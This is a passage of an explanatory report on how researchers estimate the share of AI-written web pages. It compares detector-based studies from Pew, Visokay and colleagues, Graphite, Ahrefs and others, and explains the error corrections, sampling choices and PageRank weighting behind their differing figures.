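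### How two detectors can agree on 96 percent of pages and still disagree

Pew ran 62,370 of its pages through both the open model and Pangram 3.3. Bestvater and colleagues report that the two detectors agreed on 96 percent of the pages, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.61. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement.

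Both numbers can be right because most of the pages were human-written. Suppose each detector flags 54 of 1,000 pages. If the detectors chose those pages at random, they would still agree on about 898 of the 1,000, nearly all of them pages that neither flagged. Perfect agreement would add 102 pages to that. The detectors actually agree on 960, which adds 62, and 62 / 102 is 0.61.

In this example, both detectors flag the same 34 pages, and each flags another 20 that the other does not. They agree on fewer than half of the 74 pages that at least one of them flags. Both still report a total of 5.4 percent because their disagreements cancel out, but those disagreements matter a great deal to the owner of a page that only one detector flags.

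Pew's overall percentages from the two versions were also fairly close, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Bestvater and colleagues chose the 0.2 cut-off to bring the totals together. The comparison does show that the choice of version hardly affects the upward trend.

With this cut-off, the open model flagged only about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5 percent in the later study. Visokay and colleagues probably used a lower cut-off. Their raw count also included unusually many pages from well-connected domains, where the model makes more mistakes.

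### Correcting for known errors

If the error rates are known, the true share of AI-written pages can be calculated from the flagged share. The flagged pages consist of the AI-written pages that the detector catches and the human-written pages that it wrongly flags:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

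The Rogan–Gladen correction estimates the true share of AI-written pages from the share a detector flags, using the detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 pages are AI-written, and the detector has a sensitivity of 0.725 and a false-positive rate of 0.045. It catches 1,450 of the AI-written pages and wrongly flags 360 of the 8,000 human-written ones, so it flags 1,810 pages, or 18.1 percent. The correction gives (0.181 − 0.045) / (0.725 − 0.045) = 0.136 / 0.68 = 20 percent, the true share.

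The uncorrected 18.1 percent is fairly close, but only because the two kinds of error partly cancel out. With these error rates, they cancel completely when about 14 percent of pages are AI-written. The flagged share is too high when the true share is below that level and too low when it is above. Uncorrected figures from such a detector therefore make the growth of AI text look slower than it is.

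If only 100 of the 10,000 pages are AI-written, the detector catches about 72 of them and wrongly flags about 446 human-written pages. Around 86 percent of its flags are false, but the formula still gives the correct share of AI-written pages, 1 percent.

The formula works without identifying which flags are false. It needs only their approximate number, which is quite predictable in a large sample. The average error rate can't show whether a detector is wrong about a single page or story. In October 2026, the organizers of the Caine Prize for African Writing put the winning story under review because a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI, and the case was still unresolved when Visokay and colleagues wrote about it.

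Testing several pages from the same site can make detection more accurate. A system that He, Ardi and colleagues trained to classify whole sites from Binoculars scores missed about 15 percent of machine-written sites when it tested one page per site. With 15 pages, it missed about 1.5 percent and wrongly flagged 0.12 percent of human-written sites.

The correction depends on accurate error rates. In the first example, a sensitivity of 0.90 would have given about 16 percent instead of 20. When AI text is rare, the false-positive rate matters most. In the second example, if the actual false-positive rate were 5.2 percent, as on .com domains, the formula would return 2 percent, twice the correct answer. For this reason, Visokay and colleagues used a statistical model that estimates false-positive rates separately by language, length, type of domain and position in the web's network of links,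 rather than applying one correction to the whole web. The model also includes the remaining uncertainty in the results.

Neither the April study nor Pew's report corrects for errors in this way. The correction would probably raise the April study's figure. If Pangram v3 flags almost no human pages and catches 87 percent of AI-written ones, as Pangram 4 did on RAID, 35 percent would become about 40 percent. This estimate is rough because nobody has measured what share of AI-written webpages v3 catches.

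### What happens when the models change

A trained classifier learns patterns in text from the models used to produce its training data. Open Pangram was trained on text from GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all released in 2025 or earlier, but Pew applied it to pages from as late as July 2026. When Thai and colleagues tested EditLens on text from a model absent from its training data, a combined measure of accuracy dropped from 0.90 to 0.85. He, Ardi and colleagues report that the open detectors they could afford to run miss text from the newest models, and they treat their counts of machine-written sites as lower bounds.

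If a detector becomes less sensitive while AI text spreads, its count rises more slowly than the true share. Visokay and colleagues allow for some change in sensitivity after 2021, but they acknowledge that the webpages alone cannot show whether a detector has become less sensitive or AI text has become less common.

The best commercial detectors have kept up better. Desai and colleagues tested Pangram 4.1 in November 2026 and found that it detected 97 percent of fully AI-generated texts and flagged none of 9,687 human-written English documents. Google's general-purpose Gemini 4 Carbon did just as well when given a simple instruction, with one false positive. General-purpose models could become an alternative to specialized detectors, particularly since Desai and colleagues found GPT-6.1 Sol far cheaper to run than Pangram.

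Hans and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that text from a perfect model of human language would be impossible to detect. They take the success of detectors as evidence that current models are still some way from perfect.

### How much depends on one company

The April study, Pew's report and Visokay and colleagues' paper all rely on Pangram detectors, so their results support each other less strongly than results from three separate methods would. Visokay and colleagues tested how often two Pangram versions, Pangram 4 and an open model, make the same errors. On the RAID benchmark, Pangram 4 missed 36 percent of the AI-written texts that the open model had missed, but only 4 percent of those it had caught. They left Pangram 4 out of their main estimate because including it would have counted much of the same evidence twice.

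The two versions never wrongly flagged the same pre-2022 page, so their shared errors are mainly AI text that both miss. If the studies are wrong in the same direction, they more likely undercounted AI text than overcounted it.

Visokay and colleagues added Binoculars as a second detector because it works very differently from Pangram. The two detectors' false positives were independent, but on real webpages Binoculars was barely better than chance at separating AI-written from human-written text. Their estimate therefore still depends mostly on Pangram.

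Pangram has also supported some of this research. Dolezal and colleagues received a grant to cover their use of its detector. They write that they applied for the grant only after testing the four detectors and choosing Pangram, and that the company had no role in the study's design, analysis or publication. Visokay and colleagues received free credits and declare that Pangram did not direct their decisions or review the work before its release.

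Many of the published accuracy figures come from people at Pangram. Its co-founder Emi is an author of the EditLens paper, the company's technical reports, and the study by Desai and colleagues. That study still includes one of the better outside checks, in which general-purpose models from other companies agreed with Pangram 4.1 on 93 to 98 percent of 1,000 recent news articles.

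## The share of new pages and the share of all pages

Even a perfect detector would give very different percentages depending on which pages researchers ran it on. The April study estimated the AI-written share of new pages, meaning those that appeared in a given month. The share of all pages should be lower, because the web also holds a huge number of older pages, nearly all written by humans, but it is hard to establish how much lower. In the summer of 2026, two studies measured the share of all English pages that were AI-written, using the same detector and crawls from consecutive months. One found just under 10 percent and the other about 33 percent.

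### Pew's random sample

Bestvater and colleagues at Pew Research Center randomly sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots dated January 2021 to July 2026, for a total of 490,000 pages.

In the July 2026 sample, 9.6 percent of the pages showed signs of AI authorship, according to The National's *One in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation* (2026). The sample had 10,000 randomly chosen pages, which gives a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. In the samples from before ChatGPT, the figure was around 1 percent, and most of those pages were probably false positives.

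The share has grown faster recently. On .com domains, which supply well over half of Pew's pages, it rose from 3.8 percent in the first half of 2024 to 5.5 percent a year later and 9.4 percent in 2026.

To study newer pages, Bestvater and colleagues looked only at those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. In the July 2026 crawl, 35 percent of these pages showed signs of AI authorship.

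This second figure is based on far fewer pages. Only 10 to 15 percent of pages have a date, which leaves between 1,000 and 1,500 of the 10,000, and some of those are from before ChatGPT. The margin of error is therefore at least two percentage points and probably three or more. Pew also warned that pages with a date are not typical of the web. The National left that warning out of its headline, which used "new" for pages up to three and a half years old.

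### How much of the web is recent

Pew's two percentages are connected. If r is the share of all pages that went online after ChatGPT's release, then the detector flags 35 percent of those pages and about 1 percent of the older ones, by mistake. Together they have to make up the 9.6 percent:

9.6 = 35 × r + 1 × (1 − r)

r = (9.6 − 1) / (35 − 1) = 0.25

So about a quarter of English pages would be recent. Pew doesn't publish this calculation, and it is valid only if the pages with dates are typical of all recent pages.

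Common Crawl's own statistics provide a rough check. *July 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the crawl collected 2.14 billion pages, of which 603 million, or 28 percent, were at addresses the crawler had never visited. Some of these are old pages that earlier crawls had missed, but the 28 percent leaves out pages from 2023 to 2025 that earlier crawls had already found. Unless the crawler mostly discovers old pages, recent pages probably make up well over a quarter of the crawl.

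If so, the AI share among recent pages must be lower than 35 percent, or the total would be higher than 9.6 percent. If 40 percent of pages were recent, about 22 or 23 percent of those would be flagged. If half were recent, the flagged share would be 18 percent. Pew's 35 percent may therefore be too high for recent pages in general, even if it is right for those with dates.

Such a difference could arise because publishing software typically adds a date to articles and blog posts, while homepages and product lists often have none. Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* notes that Pew's sample included forums, homepages and category pages, and argues that people use AI much more for articles than for these. If so, the dated pages would overrepresent articles and therefore AI text.

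Other errors work in the opposite direction. Some site owners update the date on an old article to make it look current, which lowers the AI share among supposedly recent pages if the text is human-written. Newspapers also date their articles carefully, and some restrict the use of AI. Dated pages seem likely to contain more AI text than undated ones, but nobody has measured this.

### Why the two 35 percents match

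Pew's figure matches the April study's 35 percent partly by coincidence, since the study's figure is for single months and Pew's covers more than three and a half years.

Suppose the monthly share rose in a straight line from zero at the end of November 2022 to 35 percent in May 2025, stayed there until July 2026, and each month contributed the same number of pages. The average for the whole period would be about 23 percent. If the share had instead kept rising at the same pace, it would have passed 50 percent by July 2026, but the average would be only about 26 percent.

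For Pew's dated pages to average 35 percent, they must come disproportionately from the later months or contain more AI text than the April study's pages did. Both are quite possible. Pages disappear over time, so a 2026 crawl probably contains more pages from 2025 than from 2023, and the dated pages probably include many articles.

The studies also differ in what they tested. Dolezal and colleagues tested one long paragraph from one page per host, while Pew tested the whole text of pages of any length and could include many from the same site. Pew's result makes it more plausible that AI contributed to about a third of recent English pages of certain kinds. It is much weaker evidence that the April figure was 35 percent rather than, say, 28 or 42.

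### A larger count, corrected for errors

Visokay and colleagues published a more elaborate estimate in October 2026. They used all 71 crawls that Common Crawl released from January 2019 to August 2026. They selected up to 20,000 domains from each crawl and then random pages within each domain, for about 72,000 pages per crawl and 5.1 million overall.

The researchers deliberately sampled more pages from well-linked domains than a random draw would have, so that they could study these separately. To estimate the figure for the whole crawl, they weighted each group of pages by its actual size in the crawl. They also corrected for false positives and missed AI text in the detectors' results.

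The estimate for August 2026 is that 23.6 percent of pages were AI-written. It covers all languages, but only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, or about 80 English words. Most individual posts, comments and reviews are shorter than that, so the estimate applies to longer text on the open web and not to social media.

The average hides large differences between languages:

| Language of the page | Share of pages, August 2026 | AI-written, August 2026 | Growth per year, February 2023 to January 2025 | Growth per year, January 2025 to August 2026 |
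|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 35.9% | 32.8% | 6.7 points | 10.8 points |
| No English | 37.3% | 17.0% | 3.7 points | 4.8 points |
| English and another language | 25.0% | 20.2% | 2.7 points | 9.2 points |
| All pages, including unknown language | 100% | 23.6% | 4.6 points | 8.1 points |

Growth therefore sped up from 4.6 to 8.1 percentage points a year, and more than half of the increase since December 2021 took place in the last 19 months. The researchers chose the dates for this comparison in advance and didn't try to find when growth changed. Pew's .com figures also show growth speeding up over roughly the same period, but both studies use the same detector, so any change in its behaviour would affect both. Neither study shows the levelling off that some counts of articles have suggested.

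Visokay and colleagues checked whether English pages have more AI text only because they are longer or more commercial. They recalculated the figures as if every language group had the same mix of page lengths, domain endings and link positions. The results barely changed, at 32.5 percent for English-only pages and 16.8 percent for pages with no English.

The figure for pages without English is the least certain in the table. The open Pangram detector misses most AI text in other languages, so the figure needs a large correction, and the size of that correction depends on assumptions. Across different versions of the statistical model, the estimate ranged from 13.3 to 18.4 percent, always below the estimate for English-only pages, which stayed between 32.2 and 33.6 percent.

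The bilingual group is mixed, because a page counts as bilingual if Common Crawl's software finds two languages on it, and a menu or footer in a second language can be enough. In the main model, these pages overtook pages without English in February 2026. In other versions of the model, this happened anywhere from August 2025 to April 2026, so the date is too uncertain to link to any particular event.

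### Links and PageRank

Visokay and colleagues sorted domains by how central they are in the web's network of links. They measured centrality with PageRank, which Google's founders developed in the 1990s to rank search results.

The usual explanation involves someone who surfs the web at random. This person keeps clicking on links and now and then jumps to a random place instead. A domain's PageRank is the share of time that the surfer spends there in the long run. In the standard version, the surfer follows a link 85 percent of the time, so

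PageRank of a domain = 0.15 / N + 0.85 × (sum of what other domains pass to it)

where N is the number of domains. Each domain divides its own PageRank equally among the domains it links to. If a domain has a PageRank of 0.02 and links to 10 others, it adds 0.85 × 0.002 = 0.0017 to each. If it links to 1,000, it adds only 0.000017 to each. A link from a prominent site with few outgoing links is therefore worth a lot. A thousand new spam sites that link to each other gain little, because none of them has much PageRank to pass on.

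PageRank is distributed extremely unequally across domains, so the researchers chose six tiers of very different sizes. The top tier contains about 900 domains in each crawl, and the tail contains 90 percent of all domains.

| Tier | Position by PageRank | Share of pages | Share of PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | First 0.001% of domains | 4.2% | 30.2% |
| Upper-middle | Up to 0.01% | 5.1% | 10.1% |
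| Middle | Up to 0.1% | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Lower-middle | Up to 1% | 15.0% | 11.8% |
| Bottom | Up to 10% | 28.3% | 15.4% |
| Tail | Remaining 90% | 38.0% | 21.3% |

In August 2026, the AI share was 11.6 percent in the top tier and 27.5 percent in the tail, and it rose with each tier in between. The bottom tier and the tail together account for 78.8 percent of the increase since December 2021.

That last number largely reflects the size of the two outer tiers. They contain about two-thirds of all pages, so they would have produced about two-thirds of the increase even if AI text had spread evenly. But the AI share rose faster there, by 24 percentage points compared with 16 in the other tiers. The outer tiers also gained pages over the period, but this explains only a small part of their contribution.

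The comparison doesn't follow the same sites over time, so it can't show whether owners of little-known sites switched to AI or new AI-written sites appeared. New sites usually have few incoming links, so they fall in the outer tiers whether a person or AI writes them.

The age of pages may explain some of the difference. A large newspaper or encyclopedia has a huge archive from before 2022, which is included in the share of all pages. A site in the top tier could therefore use AI for much of its new writing and still have a low overall share. Visokay and colleagues adjust for language, length and domain ending but have no measure of a page's age. Their figures show that AI accounts for less of what is on well-known publishers' sites, but not that these publishers have avoided using it.

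### What a random surfer would encounter

Visokay and colleagues define a second estimate that weights each page by the PageRank of its domain. This would reflect what people encounter more closely than a plain count of pages does. They describe how to calculate it, but neither the paper nor its appendices give the result.

A rough calculation from the published figures puts the weighted estimate between 15 and 23 percent. The top tier has 30.2 percent of the PageRank and an AI share of 11.6 percent, and the tail has 21.3 percent of the PageRank and an AI share of 27.5 percent. The four tiers in between must have AI shares between 11.6 and 27.5 percent.

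The overall average of 23.6 percent narrows this further, because it implies that the four middle tiers have an average AI share of about 22 percent. The weighted estimate is then 19 or 20 percent. This is approximate, because the tier sizes in the table are averages over all 71 crawls, and the sizes in August 2026 were somewhat different.

Weighting by links lowers the estimate by about four percentage points. The difference isn't larger, even though the top tier has little AI text, because more than a third of PageRank belongs to the two outer tiers. Real readers probably concentrate on a few large sites even more than a random surfer would, since they arrive through searches, apps and bookmarks. A count based on actual visits could therefore be lower still.

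### Commercial, educational and government sites

Both studies found far more AI text on .com domains than on .edu and .gov ones. The levels differ by a factor of three or more:

| Domain ending | Pew: English pages, uncorrected, 2026 | Visokay and colleagues: all languages, corrected, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .net | not reported | 20.4% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
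| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Pew's .gov figure of 0.8 percent represents about five flagged pages out of 669, and its .edu figure represents about 16 out of 1,571. Since the detector also flagged 0.2 to 0.6 percent of such pages before ChatGPT existed, Pew's data can hardly show whether AI text on government sites has increased. Universities and government offices also keep old documents online for years, which is one of several explanations that fit the numbers as well as The National's conclusion that many of these institutions are "choosing not to use AI-generated content".

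The larger study did find an increase. In early 2024, the share was already 7.0 percent for .com but only 2.1 percent for .edu and 2.5 percent for .gov. The .edu and .gov shares have more than doubled since. Differences in language, length and link position account for some of the gap between .com and .gov, which shrank from 23.6 to 18.9 percentage points when Visokay and colleagues adjusted for them. The adjustment relies heavily on the statistical model because many combinations of these features almost never occur on government sites.

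The estimate is also higher for longer pages, at 30.2 percent for pages of 300 words or more and about half that for pages under 150 words. But the researchers assume that the detector catches the same proportion of AI text at every length. If it misses a larger share of AI text on short pages, as detectors tend to, the real difference is smaller.

### How certain the 24 percent is

Visokay and colleagues give a 95 percent interval of 22.9 to 24.4 percent for their overall estimate, but the real uncertainty is larger. They refitted the model in 16 other ways, and 14 of these gave between 22.3 and 24.2 percent. One of the other two assumed that the detectors' accuracy had not changed since 2021 and gave 27.7 percent. The last assumed that the AI share never changed and gave 5.2 percent, but this version fits the data so badly that its result can be ignored.

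A pilot on a smaller set of pages revealed a more serious problem. When a detector flags more pages each month, either there is more AI text or the detector is making more mistakes on human text. The researchers can count these mistakes on pages from before 2022, but not on later pages. In the main model, they allow the false-positive rate to change once, after 2021. In the pilot, they let it drift gradually, and the final estimate ranged from 9 to 22 percent, depending on how much drift they allowed.

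They chose the single change because otherwise the assumptions about drift would largely determine the answer. That is reasonable, but it means the narrow interval is valid only if the assumption is right. It seems unlikely that false positives have increased enough to account for most of the apparent growth. For that to happen, human writing would have had to become much more like AI writing, or websites would have had to adopt designs that confuse the detector.

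There is some reason for caution, because the estimated AI share is already about 1.9 percent in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Almost all of this must be error that remained after the correction.

Binoculars, the other detector in the study, flagged only 8 to 13 percent of the recent pages that open Pangram had flagged, although it caught between 34 and 73 percent of the AI text in most benchmarks. Either Binoculars misses nearly all the AI text on today's web, or many of open Pangram's flags are wrong. The first explanation is more likely, since Binoculars is an older method and did poorly on webpages in general. Running Pangram 4, the much more accurate commercial version, on the recent pages could have settled the question, but the researchers used it only on benchmarks and on pages from before 2022.

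### Why English pages come out at 10 and 33 percent

Pew reports 9.6 percent for English pages in July 2026, and Visokay and colleagues report 32.8 percent for August. At a growth rate of 10.8 percentage points a year, the month between them explains less than one point of the difference. The crawls were also similar. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), the August crawl contained 2.14 billion pages, the same number as July's, from about as many domains.

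Error correction is an obvious candidate, because Pew didn't do any. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of Pew's human-written pages and catches 72.5 percent of the AI-written ones, the rate for open Pangram on English benchmarks. The corrected figure is

(9.6 − 1) / (72.5 − 1) = 12 percent

which closes only a tenth of the gap. To turn 9.6 percent into 32.8, the detector would have to miss almost three-quarters of all AI-written pages. Pew's check with Pangram 3.3 makes that improbable. The commercial version rarely misses AI text in tests and still produced totals close to those of the open model on the same pages.

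Correction also did little to raise the higher estimate. Values in the appendix of Visokay and colleagues imply that their model assumes open Pangram catches at least 93 percent of AI-written English pages after 2021. The detector must then have flagged between 30 and 34 percent of their English-only pages before any correction, so the shares flagged in the two studies already differed by a factor of three.

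Weighting doesn't explain the gap either, because both sampling methods should give the share of pages in the crawl, apart from random error.

The minimum length matters much more. Visokay and colleagues required at least 500 characters of main text, and only about 58 percent of the pages in the crawls had that much. Pew doesn't mention a minimum in its description of its method. If the 58 percent also applied to English pages, and none of the shorter pages were AI-written, an AI-written share of 32.8 percent among the longer pages would be 19 percent of all English pages.

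The two studies may also define English pages differently. Visokay and colleagues separate English-only pages from bilingual ones, which have less AI text. Pew doesn't say how it treated bilingual pages. If it included them in the same proportion as in the crawl, the comparable figure would be 27.6 percent for longer pages and 16 percent with short pages added.

| Adjustment | AI-written share |
|---|---|
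| English-only pages with at least 500 characters, August 2026 | 32.8% |
| After adding bilingual pages | 27.6% |
| After also adding shorter pages, if none were AI-written | 16.0% |
| Pew's July 2026 sample, corrected with illustrative error rates | 12.0% |
| Pew's July 2026 sample as reported | 9.6% |

These adjustments are rough, and neither team has published them. They reduce the gap from 23 percentage points to about four, or seven if Pew excluded bilingual pages. Both numbers are somewhat low, because some of the shorter pages surely contain AI text.

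In a similar comparison in their appendix, Visokay and colleagues estimate that the detector would flag 13 to 19 percent of all English pages if they dropped the length requirement and didn't extract the main text. Pew's 10 percent is below this range, so the estimate leaves part of the difference unexplained, although Visokay and colleagues write that the range "brackets" Pew's figure.

The remaining gap could come from the text each team gave the detector. Visokay and colleagues first removed menus, footers and similar material, while Pew used Common Crawl's text files, which contain everything in the body of the page. A shop's page might have a 120-word product description written by a chatbot, surrounded by 800 words of menus, delivery terms and names of other products. The detector would probably flag the page if it were given only the description, but the score for all 920 words could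 easily stay below Pew's cut-off of 0.2.

If extra text such as menus and delivery terms pulls all scores towards the human end, that would also fit with the lower false-positive rate in Pew's data, about 1 percent compared with 4.5 percent. But there is no direct evidence that it does. In the only related test, a small one in the April study, HTML code around a text did not change the results of a commercial version of Pangram. Menus and delivery terms are ordinary words rather than code, so they may have a different effect.

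The cut-off for classifying a page as AI-written could matter too. Pangram describes two cut-offs for its open detector. The lower one separates human text from text with any AI involvement, and the higher one separates fully AI-generated text from everything else. Pew and Visokay et al. each set their own. If the later study's cut-off is lower, as its false positives suggest, it also catches more pages that a model only lightly edited. Correction removes the extra false positives but not the lightly edited pages, because they count as AI-written under the study's definition.

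The disagreement should be easy to resolve because Common Crawl's archive is public. Either team could run the detector on the other's pages, using both versions of the text and both cut-offs. No such comparison appears to have been published by early December 2026.

Until someone does this, each figure is best read with its own denominator. The detector flags about 10 percent of all English pages, including those with hardly any text. The figure of about 33 percent is an estimate for English pages with at least a paragraph of real content, and it depends on stronger assumptions. The 24 percent figure covers pages of that length in all languages.

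### From all pages back to new ones

If a third of all longer English pages were AI-written in August 2026, the share among new pages must have been considerably higher than 35 percent. Suppose that every year a fraction q of the pages gives way to new ones, and that the pages that disappear are typical of the rest. If n is the AI share among the new pages and s the share among all pages, then

change in s per year = q × (n − s)

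From January 2025 to August 2026, the AI-written share of all English pages in the crawl averaged about 24 percent and grew by 10.8 percentage points a year. If 35 percent of new pages had been AI-written, which is 11 points above that average, about 98 percent of the English pages (10.8 / 11) would have had to be replaced each year to produce that growth. If 60 percent of new pages had been AI-written, replacing 30 percent a year would have been enough.

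AI rewrites of pages at old addresses also raise the share of all pages, although the April study leaves them out.

Which pages the crawler visits may also matter. Common Crawl's list of pages changes from one crawl to the next. In August 2026, about a third of the pages (0.7 billion of 2.14 billion) were at addresses it had never visited, up from 28 percent the month before. The AI share can therefore rise quickly if the crawler happens to find more AI-written sites, even if the rest of the web stays the same.

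## Counts of articles, whole sites and search results

The studies in the previous section counted webpages of every kind. Other researchers count only articles, whole websites or search results, and their figures range from 9 to 74 percent. Most of that range comes from differences in what they count and how much AI text a page needs to qualify.

### Half of new articles

Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026) estimates that about 50 percent of new English-language articles are primarily AI-generated. The marketing agency's researchers randomly sampled 55,400 articles from Common Crawl. Each had at least 100 words, a publication date between January 2020 and March 2026, and article markup (a label in the page's code that identifies the type of page for search engines). The sample included only pages that Graphite's own software classified as articles or listicles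 (articles in the form of lists).

The researchers ran every article through three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks, and averaged the results. For Pangram and Copyleaks, they counted an article as primarily AI-generated if it had more AI text than human text, and they counted Pangram's "AI-assisted" text as AI text. GPTZero classifies each article as a whole, and they counted both "AI" and "Mixed" articles as primarily AI-generated.

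The share of articles written by AI reached 35.9 percent within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48 percent within two years. It was 49.6 percent in the first quarter of 2025, 50.9 percent in the fourth, and 49.9 percent in the first quarter of 2026. With around 3,000 articles per quarter, the margin of error is almost two percentage points, so the brief rise above 50 percent means little. These results supersede Graphite's *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), which relied on a single detector.

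Detector errors hardly affect the total. Graphite had three recent models write 2,000 articles each, and on average the detectors missed between 0.07 and 1.97 percent of them. They also flagged between 1.4 and 1.8 percent of the 15,700 articles dated before ChatGPT, and Graphite treats those flags as false positives. Correcting for both kinds of error lowers the latest figure from 49.9 to about 49.6 percent.

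That false-positive rate is surprisingly high for Pangram, since Pangram 4 flagged almost none of the pre-2022 pages that Visokay and colleagues gave it. Graphite may have used a weaker version. The age of the copies may also explain the difference. Visokay and colleagues tested copies stored before 2022, while Graphite's appear to date from March 2026. By then, some site owners may have had a model rewrite an old article and kept the original date. If so, the detectors are more accurate than they appeared in Graphite's test, and the publication dates are less reliable.

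Graphite's share is higher than the 35 percent in the April study even though its rule is stricter, so the difference probably comes mainly from the choice of pages. Homepages and forum threads don't qualify as articles, and article markup is most useful to publishers who want search traffic.

The rarity of AI-assisted text in Graphite's sample is harder to explain. According to press reports, about half of the flagged pages in the April study were AI-assisted, but Pangram classified only 1.9 percent of Graphite's articles that way. Perhaps people tend to generate entire articles with chatbots but use them to polish "About us" pages. The two teams may also have used versions of Pangram that define AI-assisted text differently.

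### Three-quarters of new pages with any AI text

The 74 percent figure uses the loosest definition. *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* (Law, 2025) describes a test by Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software. Ahrefs took 900,000 English-language pages that its crawler had first found in April 2025, one from each domain, and ran them through a detector it was about to release to customers. The detector estimates what percentage of a page's text is AI-generated, and Ahrefs counted a page as including AI content if the estimate was above zero.

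Of the pages, 2.5 percent were entirely AI-generated, 25.8 percent were entirely human-written, and 71.7 percent were mixed. Law divides the mixed pages into smaller groups, but it isn't clear whether his percentages refer to the mixed pages or to all pages. The share of all pages with more than 40 percent AI text could therefore be anywhere from 28 to 39 percent. Counting only those pages, instead of every page with any AI text, would have led to a headline much like Gizmodo's.

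Law gives no error rates for the detector, and a count of pages with any AI text at all is especially sensitive to false positives. Suppose a detector judges a page in 20 separate passages and wrongly flags 2 percent of human passages. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one on an entirely human page is

1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33

so a third of human pages would count as containing AI text. A test on pages from before ChatGPT could show how much of the 74 percent is due to such mistakes, but Law doesn't report one.

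The figure is still plausible as a rough measure of how many people use AI somewhere in their writing. In a survey that Law cites, 87 percent of 879 content marketers said they used AI to create or help create content. However, marketers are not typical of everyone who publishes webpages.

### Nine percent of newspaper articles

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. Pangram classified 5.2 percent as AI-generated and 3.9 percent as a mixture of human and AI passages, about 9 percent in total. Graphite's figure for all English articles at that time was around 50 percent.

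Pangram detected AI use in 1.7 percent of articles at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000, compared with 9.3 percent at smaller ones. Two newspaper chains, Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, had rates above 15 percent, while Hearst's rate was below 1 percent. Weather reports had the highest rate of any topic, and articles about war and crime had some of the lowest. The rate for weather reports was 81 percent at Advance Publications, which discloses that it uses AI in them.

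AI use was also much more common in articles in languages other than English (31 percent) than in English articles (8 percent). Most of the non-English articles were in Spanish. Visokay and colleagues found the reverse for the web as a whole, with more AI text on English pages. Russell and colleagues suggest that local bilingual papers rely more on translation and other automation. To test whether machine translation causes detection errors, they translated 300 English articles into 12 languages. Translation was far more likely to hide AI use than to make a human article look AI-written.

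Pangram flagged 4.5 percent of opinion pieces in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, but only 0.7 percent of their news articles. Many of the flagged pieces were by guest writers, including senators and chief executives.

Readers would rarely know. When Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles by hand, they found only seven that disclosed AI use.

Pangram's Emi and Spero are among the paper's authors. To check Pangram's detector, the team ran GPTZero on 1,000 of the articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI-generated. GPTZero's labels matched Pangram's for 98.4 percent of the articles Pangram had labelled human and 78.4 percent of those it had labelled AI-generated. At those rates, GPTZero would flag about 8.6 percent of all the articles, close to Pangram's total, but the two detectors would differ on many individual articles.

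### How to classify a whole website

He, Ardi and colleagues look for mostly machine-written websites with a system called DeGenTWeb, which examines 15 pages per site and judges them together.

The researchers take a random sample of a site's pages and extract the main text with Trafilatura, as Dolezal and colleagues do. They keep English pages with at least 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and discard those that consist mainly of lists or fragments. They also discard pages that share more than half of their text with other pages on the site, since a disclaimer repeated on every page could distort the result. If fewer than 15 pages remain, they don't classify the site.

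Binoculars scores each remaining page on how predictable its wording is. Some pages on both human and machine-written sites get misleading scores, so the researchers use the spread of scores across the site. They calculate the nine deciles, which are the scores that 10 percent, 20 percent and so on up to 90 percent of the pages fall below. A linear support vector machine then classifies the site by multiplying each decile by a weight, adding up the results and comparing the total with a cut-off.

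The researchers needed sites of known origin to set the weights. They used 10,000 sites from an October 2014 crawl as examples of human writing. To make the machine-written sites, they had a language model describe each page of 1,172 old sites in 50 to 100 words, then write a new page from that description alone. They kept each page's original layout and replaced the old text with the new.

In tests on other sites, the system wrongly flagged 0.12 percent of human-written sites and fewer than 1 percent of sites whose human-written text a model had polished. DeGenTWeb's definition is therefore much narrower than the April study's.

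### One in five new websites

He, Ardi and colleagues applied the system to 117,069 sites that Common Crawl had archived between January 2020 and July 2026, and 7.3 percent were mostly machine-written. The share rose from 2.0 percent of sites first archived in the second half of 2022 to 25.0 percent of those first archived in the first half of 2025. It had fallen to 20.9 percent for sites first archived between January and July 2026.

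The fall probably reflects a weakness of the detector. The researchers' system detected almost all of the 45 websites they made with the site builder Wix's AI tool in April 2025, but none of the 67 they made with an updated version in September 2026. It also missed every test site made by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The system detected all 67 new Wix sites when it used Pangram instead of Binoculars, but classifying 100,000 sites that way would have cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. The researchers therefore call their figures lower bounds.

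The count includes only sites with a fair amount of prose. Of the almost 1.3 million sites the researchers selected, 9 percent had the 15 suitable pages needed to qualify. A plumber's five-page site doesn't qualify, and the share written by AI may well be different among small sites like this.

Some older sites have switched to AI. The researchers found 34,172 sites with at least four pages from before ChatGPT's release and four from after it. On 14 percent of these, the text had become clearly more machine-like by their measure. When they shuffled the dates, only about 1 percent of sites showed such a change.

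### Who runs machine-written sites

He, Ardi and colleagues found a clear financial incentive, such as advertising or a paid service, on 79.6 percent of the machine-written sites from Common Crawl and 59.9 percent of the others. Many of the machine-written sites belong to ordinary businesses, including heating contractors, restoration firms and clinics, which use the text to fill out a site meant mainly to get people to book an appointment.

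The researchers also compared how sites in their Common Crawl and search samples make money:

| | Mostly machine-written sites | Other sites |
|---|---|---|
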